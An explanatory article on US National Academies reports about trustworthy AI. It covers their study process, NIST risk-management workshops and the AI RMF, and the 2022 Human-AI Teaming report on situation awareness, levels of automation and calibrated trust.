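# US National Academies studies of trustworthy AI, human-AI teaming and safety-critical machine learning

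## How the National Academies produce a study, and the terms their AI reports use

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private institution that advises the United States on scientific and technical questions. Since 2019 they have published reports, workshop records and guidance documents on whether people can rely on artificial intelligence (AI) in military teams, cars, power grids, hospitals and scientific research. Some of these documents state the institution's position after months of argument and review, while others record what somebody said at a meeting. The two kinds are easy to confuse because they carry the same logo.

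The National Academy of Sciences, the oldest of the three academies, was founded in 1863 under a charter that Congress passed and President Lincoln signed. The National Academy of Engineering followed in 1964 and the National Academy of Medicine (originally the Institute of Medicine) in 1970, both under the same charter. Existing members elect new ones for their contributions to research or to their profession. About 6,000 volunteers a year do most of the advisory work, and many of them belong to none of the three academies.

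### From a sponsor's request to a published report

The National Academies' *Our Study Process*, in a version archived in 2016, is the fullest public account of the procedure. It describes four stages: defining the study, choosing the committee, gathering evidence and drafting, and review. In the first stage, before any outside expert has joined, staff and board members meet with the sponsor, usually a federal agency, which pays for the work. Together they write a statement of task, the set of questions the committee must answer. An executive committee of the institution's governing board must then approve the task, the work plan and the budget. It often changes them and occasionally rejects a study.

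Once the task and budget are final, the sponsor has no further control over the study. The opening negotiation is important because the statement of task determines both what the committee must cover and what it may cover. Reviewers later check that the report answers the whole task and does not go beyond it. A National Academies report may therefore leave out a danger of AI because the task did not include it. In the preface to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), for example, the committee put cybersecurity and a full treatment of the human operator outside its scope, but agreed that each deserved its own study.

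Under its *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the National Academies avoids projects that would require it to make value judgments or that would look like advocacy. This policy is awkward to apply to AI, where the question of how safe is safe enough is partly about values. The National Academies' review guidelines are a little more permissive. They allow a committee to base a conclusion mainly on a value judgment or on its own collective opinion if it says so and gives adequate reasons.

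Staff then look for committee members. They take suggestions from many sources, including National Academies sponsors, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list. Federal law requires the Academy to publish the names and short biographies of the people it intends to appoint and to give the public a reasonable chance to comment (*Federal Advisory Committee Act*, 1997, as reproduced by the US health department's Office of Research Integrity). The comment period currently lasts 20 days, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*.

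The rules on who may serve on a committee are stricter about financial interests than about opinions. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) excludes anyone who has, or whose employer has, a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". Holdings worth less than $15,000 and diversified funds do not count, and the institution can make an exception if it finds nobody else with the right expertise and discloses the conflict. People with strong views may serve if they remain open to changing them, though staff may need to add someone with contrasting views for balance. A sponsor's employees may serve in narrow circumstances, which often cover working scientists at government laboratories but not senior officials who make policy.

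Many machine learning experts work at companies, so the words "directly and predictably" matter here. The 2025 committee on machine learning finished its work with ten members. Most came from universities, but one worked at IBM and another at Microsoft. That seems consistent with the policy, since a research agenda is unlikely to directly affect either company's earnings. The policy would be harder to apply to a study of a specific rule for AI products.

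The committee gathers evidence in meetings, almost all of which are open to the public. It also reads the scientific literature, takes written submissions (which anyone may ask to see) and makes its own inquiries. It deliberates in private, and the public gets only a brief summary with a list of the members present. Committees do not usually run experiments, and *Principles and Practices* lists original data collection and modelling among the things that may call for additional institutional review. A finding in one of these reports is therefore usually a small group of specialists' agreed reading of existing research, and its reliability depends on the quality of that research and of their judgment.

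The draft then goes to outside experts whose identities the committee does not know. Under the guidelines, these reviewers are to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, rather than whether they agree. The committee must respond to their comments but need not accept them, and one or two outside monitors decide whether the responses are adequate. The sponsor receives the report only after the institution signs off, and cannot suggest changes. A committee member who disagrees with the rest may publish a dissent.

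The institution names the reviewers when it releases the report but keeps their comments and all drafts permanently confidential. This protects frank criticism but prevents outsiders from learning what the reviewers objected to or how much the committee conceded. A reviewer's name in the front matter is not an endorsement. The reviewers of the 2025 report did not see the final draft before release and were not asked to endorse its conclusions.

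The National Academies make minor factual corrections shortly after publishing a report. They do not withdraw or revise older reports when the science changes, but they may commission new ones. This is a limitation for a subject like AI, and the 2025 committee described its work as a snapshot of knowledge and practice at the end of 2024.

### Four kinds of document

The procedure above produces a *consensus study report*, which carries the most authority. Such a report "represents the position of the National Academies on the statement of task", so the position covers only the questions the committee was set. Four consensus study reports deal with the reliability and responsible development of AI. They cover teams of people and AI (2022), responsible computing research (2022), testing AI for the Air Force (2023) and machine learning in safety-critical systems (2025). Safety-critical systems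 are engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment.

*Workshop proceedings* record what was said at an event. The opinions in them are the speakers' own and "are not endorsed by other participants, the planning committee, or the National Academies". Reviewers check whether the text reflects the discussion accurately and attributes each view to a named participant, so a speaker's mistaken claim would pass if it were reported accurately. The 2021 conflict-of-interest policy does not cover committees that plan workshops. Proceedings are still useful for learning what practitioners worried about at the time. The workshops held for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, produced documents of this kind.

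A *rapid expert consultation* is a short document by named specialists on a narrow, urgent question that has enough evidence to support an answer. The institution reviews it before release, but its contents "are considered those of the authors and do not contain policy recommendations". The National Academies also tell prospective sponsors that these consultations include no consensus findings or conclusions.

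A *NAM special publication* comes from the National Academy of Medicine alone, under the names of its authors or editors. The main works on AI in health care, from 2019 and 2025, are special publications. These publications do not go through the consensus process or state the position of the National Academies as a whole, although they can resemble consensus reports in their book length and extensive guidance.

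### How a model learns, and where its training stops helping

Ordinary software starts from a written specification, whereas a machine learning model gets its behaviour from data. Much of the vocabulary in the AI reports describes the problems this causes. The example of a car's camera system that has to recognise pedestrians is enough to introduce these terms.

The builders collect a large set of street images. People draw a box around each person in each image and attach the label "pedestrian". The model itself is a neural network, a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turns the pixels of an image into a prediction of what is there and where. A *loss function* measures how wrong the predictions are. A missed person adds to the loss, and so does a lamp post that the network classifies as a person, or a box in the wrong place. Training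 is the repeated adjustment of the parameters to bring down the average loss. With n images x₁ to xₙ, correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a network f with parameters θ, the training algorithm searches for the θ that makes this quantity small:

(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Training loss rarely reaches zero. The National Academies committee points out that even if it did, that would not guarantee zero loss on the images the camera captures once the car is on the road. Mathematical bounds on that later loss exist, but they depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

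Because training minimizes the average loss, statistical learning tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Suppose that one pedestrian in a thousand in the training images uses a wheelchair. A network that misses every wheelchair user but detects everyone else still detects 99.9 percent of pedestrians, and correcting the fault would barely lower the average loss.

The *operational domain* is the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work and which its training data should cover. For the pedestrian camera, it might be city streets in daylight and dry weather. The 2025 report is not quite consistent in how it uses the term. Its summary equates the domain with whatever the training data cover, while the engineering chapter treats it as something the designers specify and the data may fail to cover. The second usage is more helpful because, under the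 first, the data could have no gaps inside the domain. Ideally, the car also has a detector that detects when the car has left its domain and stops it from operating there. The detector could use satellite positioning for location and a camera to check for fog. If it relies on machine learning, it will make mistakes too.

*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data encountered in use. The National Academies committee gives three causes, all of which could affect the camera. First, the training images may cover part of the domain poorly, for example because the team took them in summer, when few people wore heavy coats. Second, some images may come from a simulator, which is a sensible way to obtain pictures of a child running into the road, but simulated children don't look quite like real ones. Third, the mix of people the car encounters may change.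 If the car moves to a district with a large rehabilitation hospital, where wheelchair users are common, a once-rare error may occur daily, even though the car is still within its domain and the network hasn't changed. The committee gives the medical example of a system that is trained on images from a university hospital and then used in a hospital with different patients, such as one that treats mostly veterans.

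A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. The initial training usually needs no human labels, because the network learns by predicting one part of the data from the rest, such as the next word of a sentence or a missing patch of an image. Builders of the pedestrian camera could start from such a model and train it further on labelled street scenes. They would benefit from what the model had already learned about how people look, but they would find it harder to say which conditions the training covered, because nobody assembled those billions of images and texts specifically for street crossings.

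### Reliability, robustness, resilience and assurance

Engineers distinguish three qualities that people conflate in everyday speech. The definitions in the 2025 National Academies report draw on a 2019 engineering magazine article by G. Zissis.

*Reliability* means performing well under controlled and expected conditions. The camera is reliable if it consistently finds pedestrians on a dry street at noon. *Robustness* means continuing to perform well when conditions differ somewhat from the expected ones, such as in drizzle, in low sun or with a smear on the lens. *Resilience* means performing, or recovering, under conditions that nobody predicted. Suppose someone crosses the road in an inflatable dinosaur costume. The network has no category for this and may well fail to recognise a person, but the car can still slow down, leave a very wide margin around the moving object and approach carefully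 until its sensors get a better view. Resilience therefore depends on the whole car, including its brakes, and not only on the camera.

The distinction between robustness and resilience is less sharp than these definitions suggest. The committee's summary ties robustness to "a known range of perturbations", so the difference depends on which conditions the engineers anticipated. A team can check robustness to drizzle with a few thousand wet images, but it is much harder to test for unforeseen conditions, because writing a test for a condition requires foreseeing it. The same problem arises in the committee's discussion of collecting examples of novel objects, since a team that has such examples will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel.

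*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required. The committee does not formally define the term, but uses it in this sense when it explains that test and evaluation should produce evidence that components and complete systems will work as expected in the real world. A high score on a set of test images gives some assurance about the camera under the conditions in those images. To be confident in the whole car, engineers also need evidence about the brakes, the other sensors, the domain detector and how they all work together. They often present this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

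### The main documents

Each consensus study and workshop in the table belongs to one of the institution's standing boards, which oversee particular fields. The special publications have no such board.

| Title | Year | Kind | Responsible board |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* | 2019 | NAM special publication | None (National Academy of Medicine) |
| *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (a NIST workshop) | 2021 | Workshop proceedings | Computer Science and Telecommunications Board |
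| *Human-AI Teaming* | 2022 | Consensus study report | Board on Human-Systems Integration |
| *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* | 2022 | Consensus study report | Computer Science and Telecommunications Board |
| *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (an Air Force study) | 2023 | Consensus study report | Air Force Studies Board |
| *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* | 2025 | Consensus study report | Computer Science and Telecommunications Board |
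| *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* | 2025 | NAM special publication | None (National Academy of Medicine) |

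## Workshops for the standards agency NIST on trustworthiness and risk management

NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and standards that others may adopt, but it does not regulate AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that want a method for handling the risks of AI. NIST paid for two National Academies workshops on the subject, one nearly two years before the framework came out and one about eighteen months after. The opinions below come from the workshops' proceedings and are those of individual speakers.

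### The two workshops

The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021) records the first workshop, held on 3 and 4 March 2021. The planning committee's job was to clarify the idea of trustworthiness by going through the qualities that might make it up, rather than starting from a definition. Elham Tabassi of NIST opened the meeting by saying the agency wanted to move from ethical principles to specific engineering requirements. She named seven: safety, security, interpretability, privacy, fairness, robustness and generalizability (performing reliably on real-world data from outside the training and test sets).

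The speakers came from banks, regulators, hospitals, universities and technology companies. Mark Sendak of Duke University described Sepsis Watch, a tool that flags hospital patients at high risk of sepsis, which his team developed with the front-line staff who would rely on it. Deborah Prince of Underwriters Laboratories presented UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It requires designers to make a safety case, and it grades its criteria from mandatory to recommended. Chris Hart, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, was less sure that aviation's methods would carry over to AI, because airline pilots are highly trained and most users of AI are not.

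NIST funded the second workshop, which ran over four sessions in June and July 2024, three of them online. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records it. The framework already existed, and the planning committee had to look for approaches that NIST could put into a more detailed guidance document. Tabassi returned at the end to answer questions about the framework.

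### Whether anyone can measure trustworthiness

Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University told the 2021 workshop that trustworthiness was too vague a concept for engineers. She wanted to separate people's feelings of trust from the question of whether a system behaves as intended. Her method is to alter the data, record which alterations make the system perform worse, and estimate how often each will occur in use. The results describe the situations in which a user such as a hospital can use the tool. Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research also favoured checkable properties. He said that nobody can write down the acceptable output for every input to a learned system, but developers can check more modest conditions, such as that a small change in the input doesn't cause a large change in the output.

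Susan Dumais, also of Microsoft Research, thought trustworthiness was too human-centred to measure simply. Jeannette Wing of Columbia University took a position in between. She thought many of the relevant qualities may never have a formal metric, but researchers should develop metrics for as many as they can.

In a session recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that by 2024 some researchers had stopped measuring trustworthiness because they had concluded that no universal notion of it exists. They were studying more specific properties and behaviours instead. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind replied that people were still measuring trustworthiness but had started to call it "safety". The two shared the complaint that evaluators measure what is easy to measure. Weidinger gave the example of chatbots' addictiveness,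 which is hard to quantify but could do harm.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools for race, ethnicity and sex, but not for disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that when advocates asked why, the answer was that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. That is one advocate's account, but it supports Weidinger's worry. Saria's method looks like the most usable of the proposals, although it only covers alterations that the testers think of.

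### A quality of the model or of the whole system

Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google gave the 2021 workshop an example of a fault in the model. Developers often train models to recognise serious skin lesions using photographs of patients who have already had surgery. The models learn to rely on the surgical scars, so they do badly on patients who need surgery but haven't had it yet. Testing the models on more photographs from the same source would not reveal the problem.

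Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University said the trustworthiness of software that grades school essays matters most when somebody disputes a grade, though people usually judge the software by its accuracy. In a dispute, the student depends on the teacher, the school board and the appeals process as well as the algorithm. Nicolas Economou, who ran the legal technology company H5, said people who operate tools that search for documents in lawsuits typically think the tools are more accurate than NIST's measurements showed.

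Most of the 2024 speakers who addressed the question wanted to evaluate whole systems. Weidinger described a review that found most existing evaluations examine the model in isolation. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University observed that in banking and medicine a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision, and that making a prediction can change the person it is about. He wanted randomized trials lasting years. In the next session, covered in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that the self-driving car company Cruise had expanded to San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses. She concluded that nobody should assume a system built for one setting will work in another.

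NIST launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In the National Academies' *Widening Participation in the Design, Development, and Deployment of AI Tools* (2025), Gabriella Waters of NIST described its three parts: tests of the model, "red teaming" (structured attempts to find flaws) and field tests with several thousand people in realistic settings. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face thought the programme still paid too little attention to testing complete systems.

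### Who inside an organisation has to act

Cummings argued that every organisation whose AI could cause harm should have a chief AI officer who understands the technology and knows what other expertise to call on. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that employees keep quiet about safety concerns when the hierarchy is oppressive or when they fear looking incompetent. Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but had little authority in their team and had to compromise on practices they thought important.

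These views are compatible, but an organisation that follows only the first may gain little from the money it spends, because an officer can't respond if nobody gives a warning. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, added that rewarding staff for being accident-free can teach them not to report accidents.

The speakers disagreed more about training. In 2021 Wing recommended it, citing the gains from training a specialised IT workforce, while Dumais doubted that anyone could adequately train all the users of AI. Waters, speaking for NIST in 2024, said organisations must make all their employees AI-literate.

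Others doubted that organisations could oversee themselves. Daniel Ho of Stanford wanted outside auditors, who would themselves be audited, because federal agencies often lack the staff. Christina Colclough of The Why Not Lab, a consultancy on technology and work, said that frameworks such as NIST's offer limited help to workers who lack basic legal protections.

### What NIST means by "trustworthy AI"

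In the 2023 framework, NIST describes trustworthy AI by seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: evidence shows that the system does its intended job and keeps doing it under the expected conditions;
- safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or recovers from them;
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system, and somebody answers for its results;
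- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information and people's control over it;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

The first characteristic is the foundation for the rest, since a system that doesn't do its job is of little use however private or transparent it is. NIST expects the characteristics to conflict at times and leaves organisations to balance them for each use. Trustworthiness in this sense describes a system in its setting, while trust is an attitude of the person using it, who can trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

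The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A bank, for example, could apply these functions to a model that estimates whether loan applicants will repay.

*Govern* covers arrangements for all the bank's AI. Senior executives accept responsibility for decisions about AI risks. The bank writes down who may approve or suspend a model, sets rules for software it buys, and gives employees a way to raise concerns.

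*Map* means working out the setting, so the bank records what the model is for, whom it affects, which laws apply and what could go wrong. For example, its data might show repayment only for past borrowers, and so reveal little about the kinds of applicant it used to refuse. Erie Meyer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in 2024 that existing duties to explain credit decisions still apply when a lender uses AI, so a bank that can't explain the model's refusals should end the project at this stage.

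*Measure* means testing the model against the seven characteristics and documenting whatever the bank cannot test. Fairness is especially difficult to measure. Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania told the 2021 workshop that the various numerical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. In the following made-up case, the bank can equalise approval rates or error rates between two groups, but not both. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so it makes no errors in either group, but it approves 80 percent of A and 60 percent of B. If the bank insists on approving 70 percent of each, it must refuse 100 people in A who would have repaid and lend to 100 people in B who will default. It then wrongly refuses 12.5 percent of the good borrowers in A and none of those in B.

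Under *Manage*, the bank acts on the results. It may drop the model, change the cut-off, send borderline cases to a loan officer, or accept the remaining risk. If it uses the model, it needs a process for appeals, a way to switch the model off, and continued monitoring, because a recession could change who repays.

### How much of the framework came from the workshop

Several themes of the 2021 workshop reappear in the framework, while its proposals for new institutions mostly do not.

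| Point raised in 2021 | Counterpart in the 2023 framework |
|---|---|
| Study people and software together (Deirdre Mulligan) | Yes. NIST treats AI systems as "socio-technical" |
| Keep testing after deployment (Anupam Datta) | Yes, under measure and manage |
| Design for failure as well as performance (Susan Dumais) | Yes. Manage includes overriding or switching off a system |
| Build a system for reporting errors, as in medicine (Aleksander Madry) | Partly. Organisations report incidents to those affected, with no central system |
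| Use inherently interpretable models for credit approval (Agus Sudjianto) | No. NIST prescribes no type of model |
| Grade criteria from mandatory to recommended, as in UL 4600 (Deborah Prince) | No. Every item is voluntary |
| Set up outside review boards for each sector (Jeannette Wing) | No |

None of this shows that the workshop influenced the framework. Tabassi already had most of the final list when she came to the meeting. The clearest addition is "accountable and transparent". Speakers argued for audit trails, disclosure and a right of appeal, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had already included transparency and accountability in its 2019 AI principles. NIST also consulted many other people before 2023. In its 2025 preface, the National Academies committee on safety-critical machine learning traced the framework's origins to a taxonomy of AI risks that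 NIST wrote in 2021, without mentioning the workshop.

The framework's influence on the workshops is easier to establish than the reverse. Nathanael Fast, who helped plan the 2024 sessions, said the committee used the framework to design each of them.

### How much is enough

The voluntary framework recommends no safety thresholds, so a bank could follow all four functions and still not know whether a 12.5 percent error rate in one group is too high. In the last 2024 session, recorded in the National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025), Tabassi said this was because there are so many ways to assess and reduce risk. The right tests depend on the context, the type of risk, the size of the impact and the community affected. The framework leaves the acceptable level of risk to organisations and to the laws and industry norms that bind them. Under the framework, development and deployment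 should stop when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but it gives no numbers for either condition, so critics can fairly object that it doesn't tell organisations when to stop.

This is a reasonable answer for a document that has to cover both film recommendations and surgical robots. David Palmer of the Federal Reserve Board had similarly argued in 2021 that detailed rules for AI would be hard to write and probably less useful because the technology changes so quickly. The weakness is that, where no law sets a limit, the organisation that profits from a system also decides how much risk other people should bear.

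Other speakers wanted somebody else to set the limits. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy would prohibit systems that nobody can control after deployment. Jill Crisman of the UL Digital Safety Research Institute wanted outside bodies to certify AI tools. Meyer said that explicit rules are easier for new companies to follow and harder for established ones to evade. But even binding rules need enforcement, and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society reported that many companies had not published audits under New York's hiring law.

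### The framework and NIST's AI institute in 2026

The framework remains voluntary, and version 1.0 is still current. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction directly affects the govern function, which has a heading on workforce diversity and inclusion. It also conflicts with much of the 2024 workshop, whose first session was about bringing marginalised groups into the design of AI.

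NIST has begun to add more specific guidance. In April 2026 it announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page that it was planning a version of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure. In August it published a draft method for organisations that want to design their own AI evaluations, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute. In the draft, NIST rejects one-size-fits-all tests, so it still seems to hold the position that Tabassi defended.

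A separate institute within NIST, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, tests the most capable models. In June 2024 its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said it would test these models directly and look first for capabilities that could threaten national security (Kelly 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 the Trump administration announced that it intended to test such models before their public release, a job that would fall to CAISI. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) welcomed government oversight but objected to relying on laboratory tests alone, citing CAISI's view that monitoring after deployment is crucial.

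## The 2022 report on human-AI teaming for the Air Force

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is a National Academies consensus study report on the research needed to develop AI systems that would work alongside the US Air Force officers who plan and direct military operations. The 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory paid for the study through an intermediary, the Wright Brothers Institute. Mica Endsley of SA Technologies chaired the committee. The report uses her 1988 definition of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, as its main concept.

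The eleven committee members had nine months, starting in May 2021, to review the research on human-AI teaming, find the gaps and set priorities. They read the literature and held a two-day online workshop. The committee describes the setting as what the military calls multi-domain operations, in which commanders coordinate forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The military hopes that AI will sort the growing volume of surveillance data, draft mission plans and speed up targeting. A separate study in 2023 examined how the Air Force tests such systems.

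The committee uses "AI" to mean highly capable automation that handles perception and thinking. This definition makes forty years of research on people and automation relevant, and many of the report's findings come from that research because the committee had few studies of AI to draw on. *Trusted Partners*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the same imbalance in research on trust, where much of the work concerns automated or traditional expert systems and notably less concerns AI.

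### Why the committee thought AI would need people

The National Academies committee's main conclusion is that, for the foreseeable future, AI will not be good enough to recognise or act in most unfamiliar situations. The committee's four reasons are easiest to see in a program that identifies vehicles in drone footage.

The program is brittle, meaning that it works well only in situations covered by its programming or training data. If it learned from desert footage, it may assign a snow-covered truck to one of the categories it already has. It also has perceptual limits, so smoke or a poor signal can make it misread the image, and any later reasoning starts from that wrong input. It may contain hidden biases from a narrow set of training images, and these are hard to find because people cannot easily inspect how it reaches its answers. It also has no model of causation, so it can match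 the pattern of a convoy but cannot work out what the convoy would do if somebody destroyed the bridge ahead.

The committee overstated its case when it wrote that AI cannot predict future events or simulate the effects of potential actions. Programs that play the board game Go were already doing both within fixed rules. The claim is more reasonable for war, where nobody knows the full rules and the enemy is trying to exploit the program's weaknesses. In the report's second chapter, *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, the committee went further and thought it highly unlikely that even future generations of AI would resolve such unstructured problems in the time a mission allows. It argued that these tasks often rule out training under realistic conditions. That is a real obstacle, but the committee did not forecast how AI methods might change.

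If AI is inadequate in novel situations, people must do a substantial part of the work. But decades of research have found that people are bad at stepping in when automation fails.

### Situation awareness and how people lose it

Endsley's definition of situation awareness has three levels. For example, an officer in an air operations centre perceives a radar contact, understands that it is an unidentified aircraft leaving its normal route, and projects that it will reach a tanker plane in six minutes. An officer with only the first level has data but can't do much with it. In a team, each member needs the awareness their own job requires. The same storm matters to the air planner because it affects flight patterns and to the army planner because it affects supply vehicles.

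The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count is of limited use without the number of studies that looked for such a link and failed to find one. Still, the idea is hard to dispute, since people who misunderstand a situation will usually handle it badly.

Automation gradually reduces this awareness. When the system works, the operator turns to other tasks, which is often why the organisation bought it. Watching a machine also holds attention less well than doing the job, and the display may give little feedback about what the machine is doing. Operators may trust the system too much and check it less often, which researchers call complacency. When something unusual happens, the operator is slow to notice and understand the problem, faces a sudden rush of work, and must use manual skills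 that have faded. Engineers call this being "out of the loop".

This leads to what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its operators are to have the information they need when they must take over. Invented numbers show how improving reliability can either increase or reduce losses. Suppose a system fails on 100 of every 10,000 missions and its operators rescue 80 of those, leaving 20 losses. An improved version fails on only 50, but its operators are now so inattentive that they rescue only 15, leaving 35 losses. If failures fall to 10 and the operators rescue 3, there are only 7 losses.

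Because of the conundrum, improving the AI can make the whole team perform worse, though this does not justify keeping automation unreliable. The Air Force cannot detect such a decline by testing the AI alone.

Some systems don't have this problem because nobody has to take over from them. The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The National Academies committee notes that the system has been credited with saving several lives, although it may make pilots complacent.

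### Levels of automation

A designer can limit the damage by choosing which parts of a task to automate. Researchers call the division of a task between person and machine the *level of automation*. The committee reviewed experiments in which researchers varied this level in simulated tasks and measured the operators' workload, awareness and performance. The results depended heavily on which part of the task the machine performed.

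| What the AI does | What tends to happen to the person |
|---|---|
| Gathers and combines information | Awareness improves, with the least risk of falling out of the loop |
| Recommends a decision | Decisions improve when the advice is right, but people often copy the error when it is wrong |
| Carries out a person's instructions | Some work disappears, but the person may have to monitor the system or may lose awareness |
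| Handles the whole function | Awareness is lowest, and recovery from a failure is hardest |

Copying the machine's errors is a particular problem when people are supposed to catch them. If a person and a program each err independently on 10 percent of cases, both will be wrong on only 1 percent, but if the person accepts half of the program's mistakes, that rises to 5 percent.

The committee found that people stay more aware under intermediate levels of automation, which leave them some of the work, than under full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. In cyber defence, for instance, an attack can unfold too quickly for anyone to approve each response. The person is "on the loop", meaning they can switch the system off or change its behaviour but can't be expected to catch an error before it takes effect.

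The level of automation can also change during a mission. The system changes it in *adaptive* automation, while the operator changes it in *adaptable* automation. A 2021 review by Calhoun found that adaptable automation generally gave better results for workload and performance and that people preferred it, though the evidence was limited. But an operator may be too busy to hand over a task when doing so would help most.

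Several researchers and the Defense Science Board have criticised the idea of levels of automation, objecting that it has little scientific basis, assumes a fixed division of labour and treats people and machines as interchangeable. The committee regards these criticisms as refuted, citing replies by Kaber and by Endsley, the committee's chair. The replies are persuasive about fixed divisions, since a level can change over time and differ between parts of a task. But "refuted" is a strong word, given that Endsley is a party to the dispute.

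Designers still find the levels useful. *Designing by Degree*, a later study of an uncrewed naval vessel, asked experts to evaluate three ways of dividing the work. The experts thought the most realistic one used a mixture of levels, with different levels at different stages of a decision.

### Transparency and explanation

Operators can stay more aware if they can see what the AI is doing, and the National Academies committee distinguishes two ways to help them. *Display transparency* shows in real time what the system is doing, its level of confidence and what it will probably do next. *Explainability* provides the reasons for a result, usually afterwards. For example, a display might show an officer that the AI is about to redirect a drone because it estimates a 60 percent chance that an object is a missile launcher. An explanation in the debriefing could show which image features led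 to that estimate. The officer can use only the display during a fast operation, but the explanation improves their understanding for the next mission.

In 2016, Mercado and colleagues measured the effect of such displays in an experiment. Participants worked with a software agent whose recommendations were sometimes wrong. One display gave basic information, a second added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added its uncertainty. Adding the reasoning increased correct use of the agent by 11 percent and correct rejection of it by 12 percent. Adding uncertainty increased correct use by only a further 2 percent, but correct rejection by a further 14 percent. Information about uncertainty therefore mainly helped participants notice bad advice, which is what a supervisor most needs to do. Participants did not report a higher workload.

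A review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies also found that transparency reduces the out-of-the-loop problem. The studies had mixed results on whether information about uncertainty raises trust, and one found that it increased workload. The kinds of information displayed also varied so much across the studies that the committee could not tell which kind is most useful.

People monitor reliable automation badly, and a display can't help an operator who isn't looking at it, so the committee wanted research on ways to draw operators' attention to unusual events. Some specialists doubt that anyone can study an AI's status during a battle and would put most of the information in briefings before the mission and reviews after it.

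Explanations tend to increase users' trust in an AI, and studies have found that this can happen even when the explanation contains no meaningful information. An officer may then rely on the AI more without being better able to tell when it is wrong.

### Calibrated trust

Many researchers in this field think a person's trust in a system should be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches what the system can do. An officer with calibrated trust accepts the vehicle-recognition program's answers in clear daylight and checks them at dusk.

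The National Academies committee cites conflicting results on whether calibration is enough. One explanation is that knowing when a program fails is useful only if the person can do better in those cases. If the program and the officer both misidentify vehicles at dusk, even perfect knowledge of the program's weakness does not help. It may also be sensible to rely on a program that performs worse than a person at a minor task, because this frees the person for something more important.

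The committee thought researchers had defined trust too narrowly, as a willingness to rely on a machine or follow its advice. A squadron leader may distrust a perfectly working AI system because it has sent a drone to help another unit. The AI has information the squadron leader lacks, and the two are now pursuing different goals. A more accurate recognition program would not fix this. The committee therefore wanted research on transparency and on *directability*, each team member's ability to influence what the other does. An officer needs directability to change a plan that transparency has shown to be bad.

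It also suggested measuring distrust separately from trust, since some evidence indicates that they are distinct attitudes rather than opposite ends of one scale.

### An AI pilot with two human teammates

Most of this evidence comes from people who supervise machines, but the synthetic-teammate experiments came closer to actual teamwork. Three team members operated a simulated drone together, and in some teams an AI system replaced the human pilot. Each member had information that the others needed, so success depended on sharing it at the right moment.

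The National Academies committee reports that the AI pilot could communicate with its two human teammates in a restricted form of English but failed to coordinate with them. Unlike a good human teammate, it didn't anticipate what information the others would need and supply it before they asked. They had to request it, which delayed their work on targets. The humans then adopted the AI's way of working, and coordination eventually broke down across the whole team.

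This is probably the most useful experimental result in the report, because a test of the AI pilot alone would not have revealed the fault. It also suggests that one poor teammate can change how the others treat each other. In the same research, a synthetic teammate that modelled good coordination could subtly coach the human members. Similar coaching also improved teamwork in mock resuscitation exercises for hospital staff.

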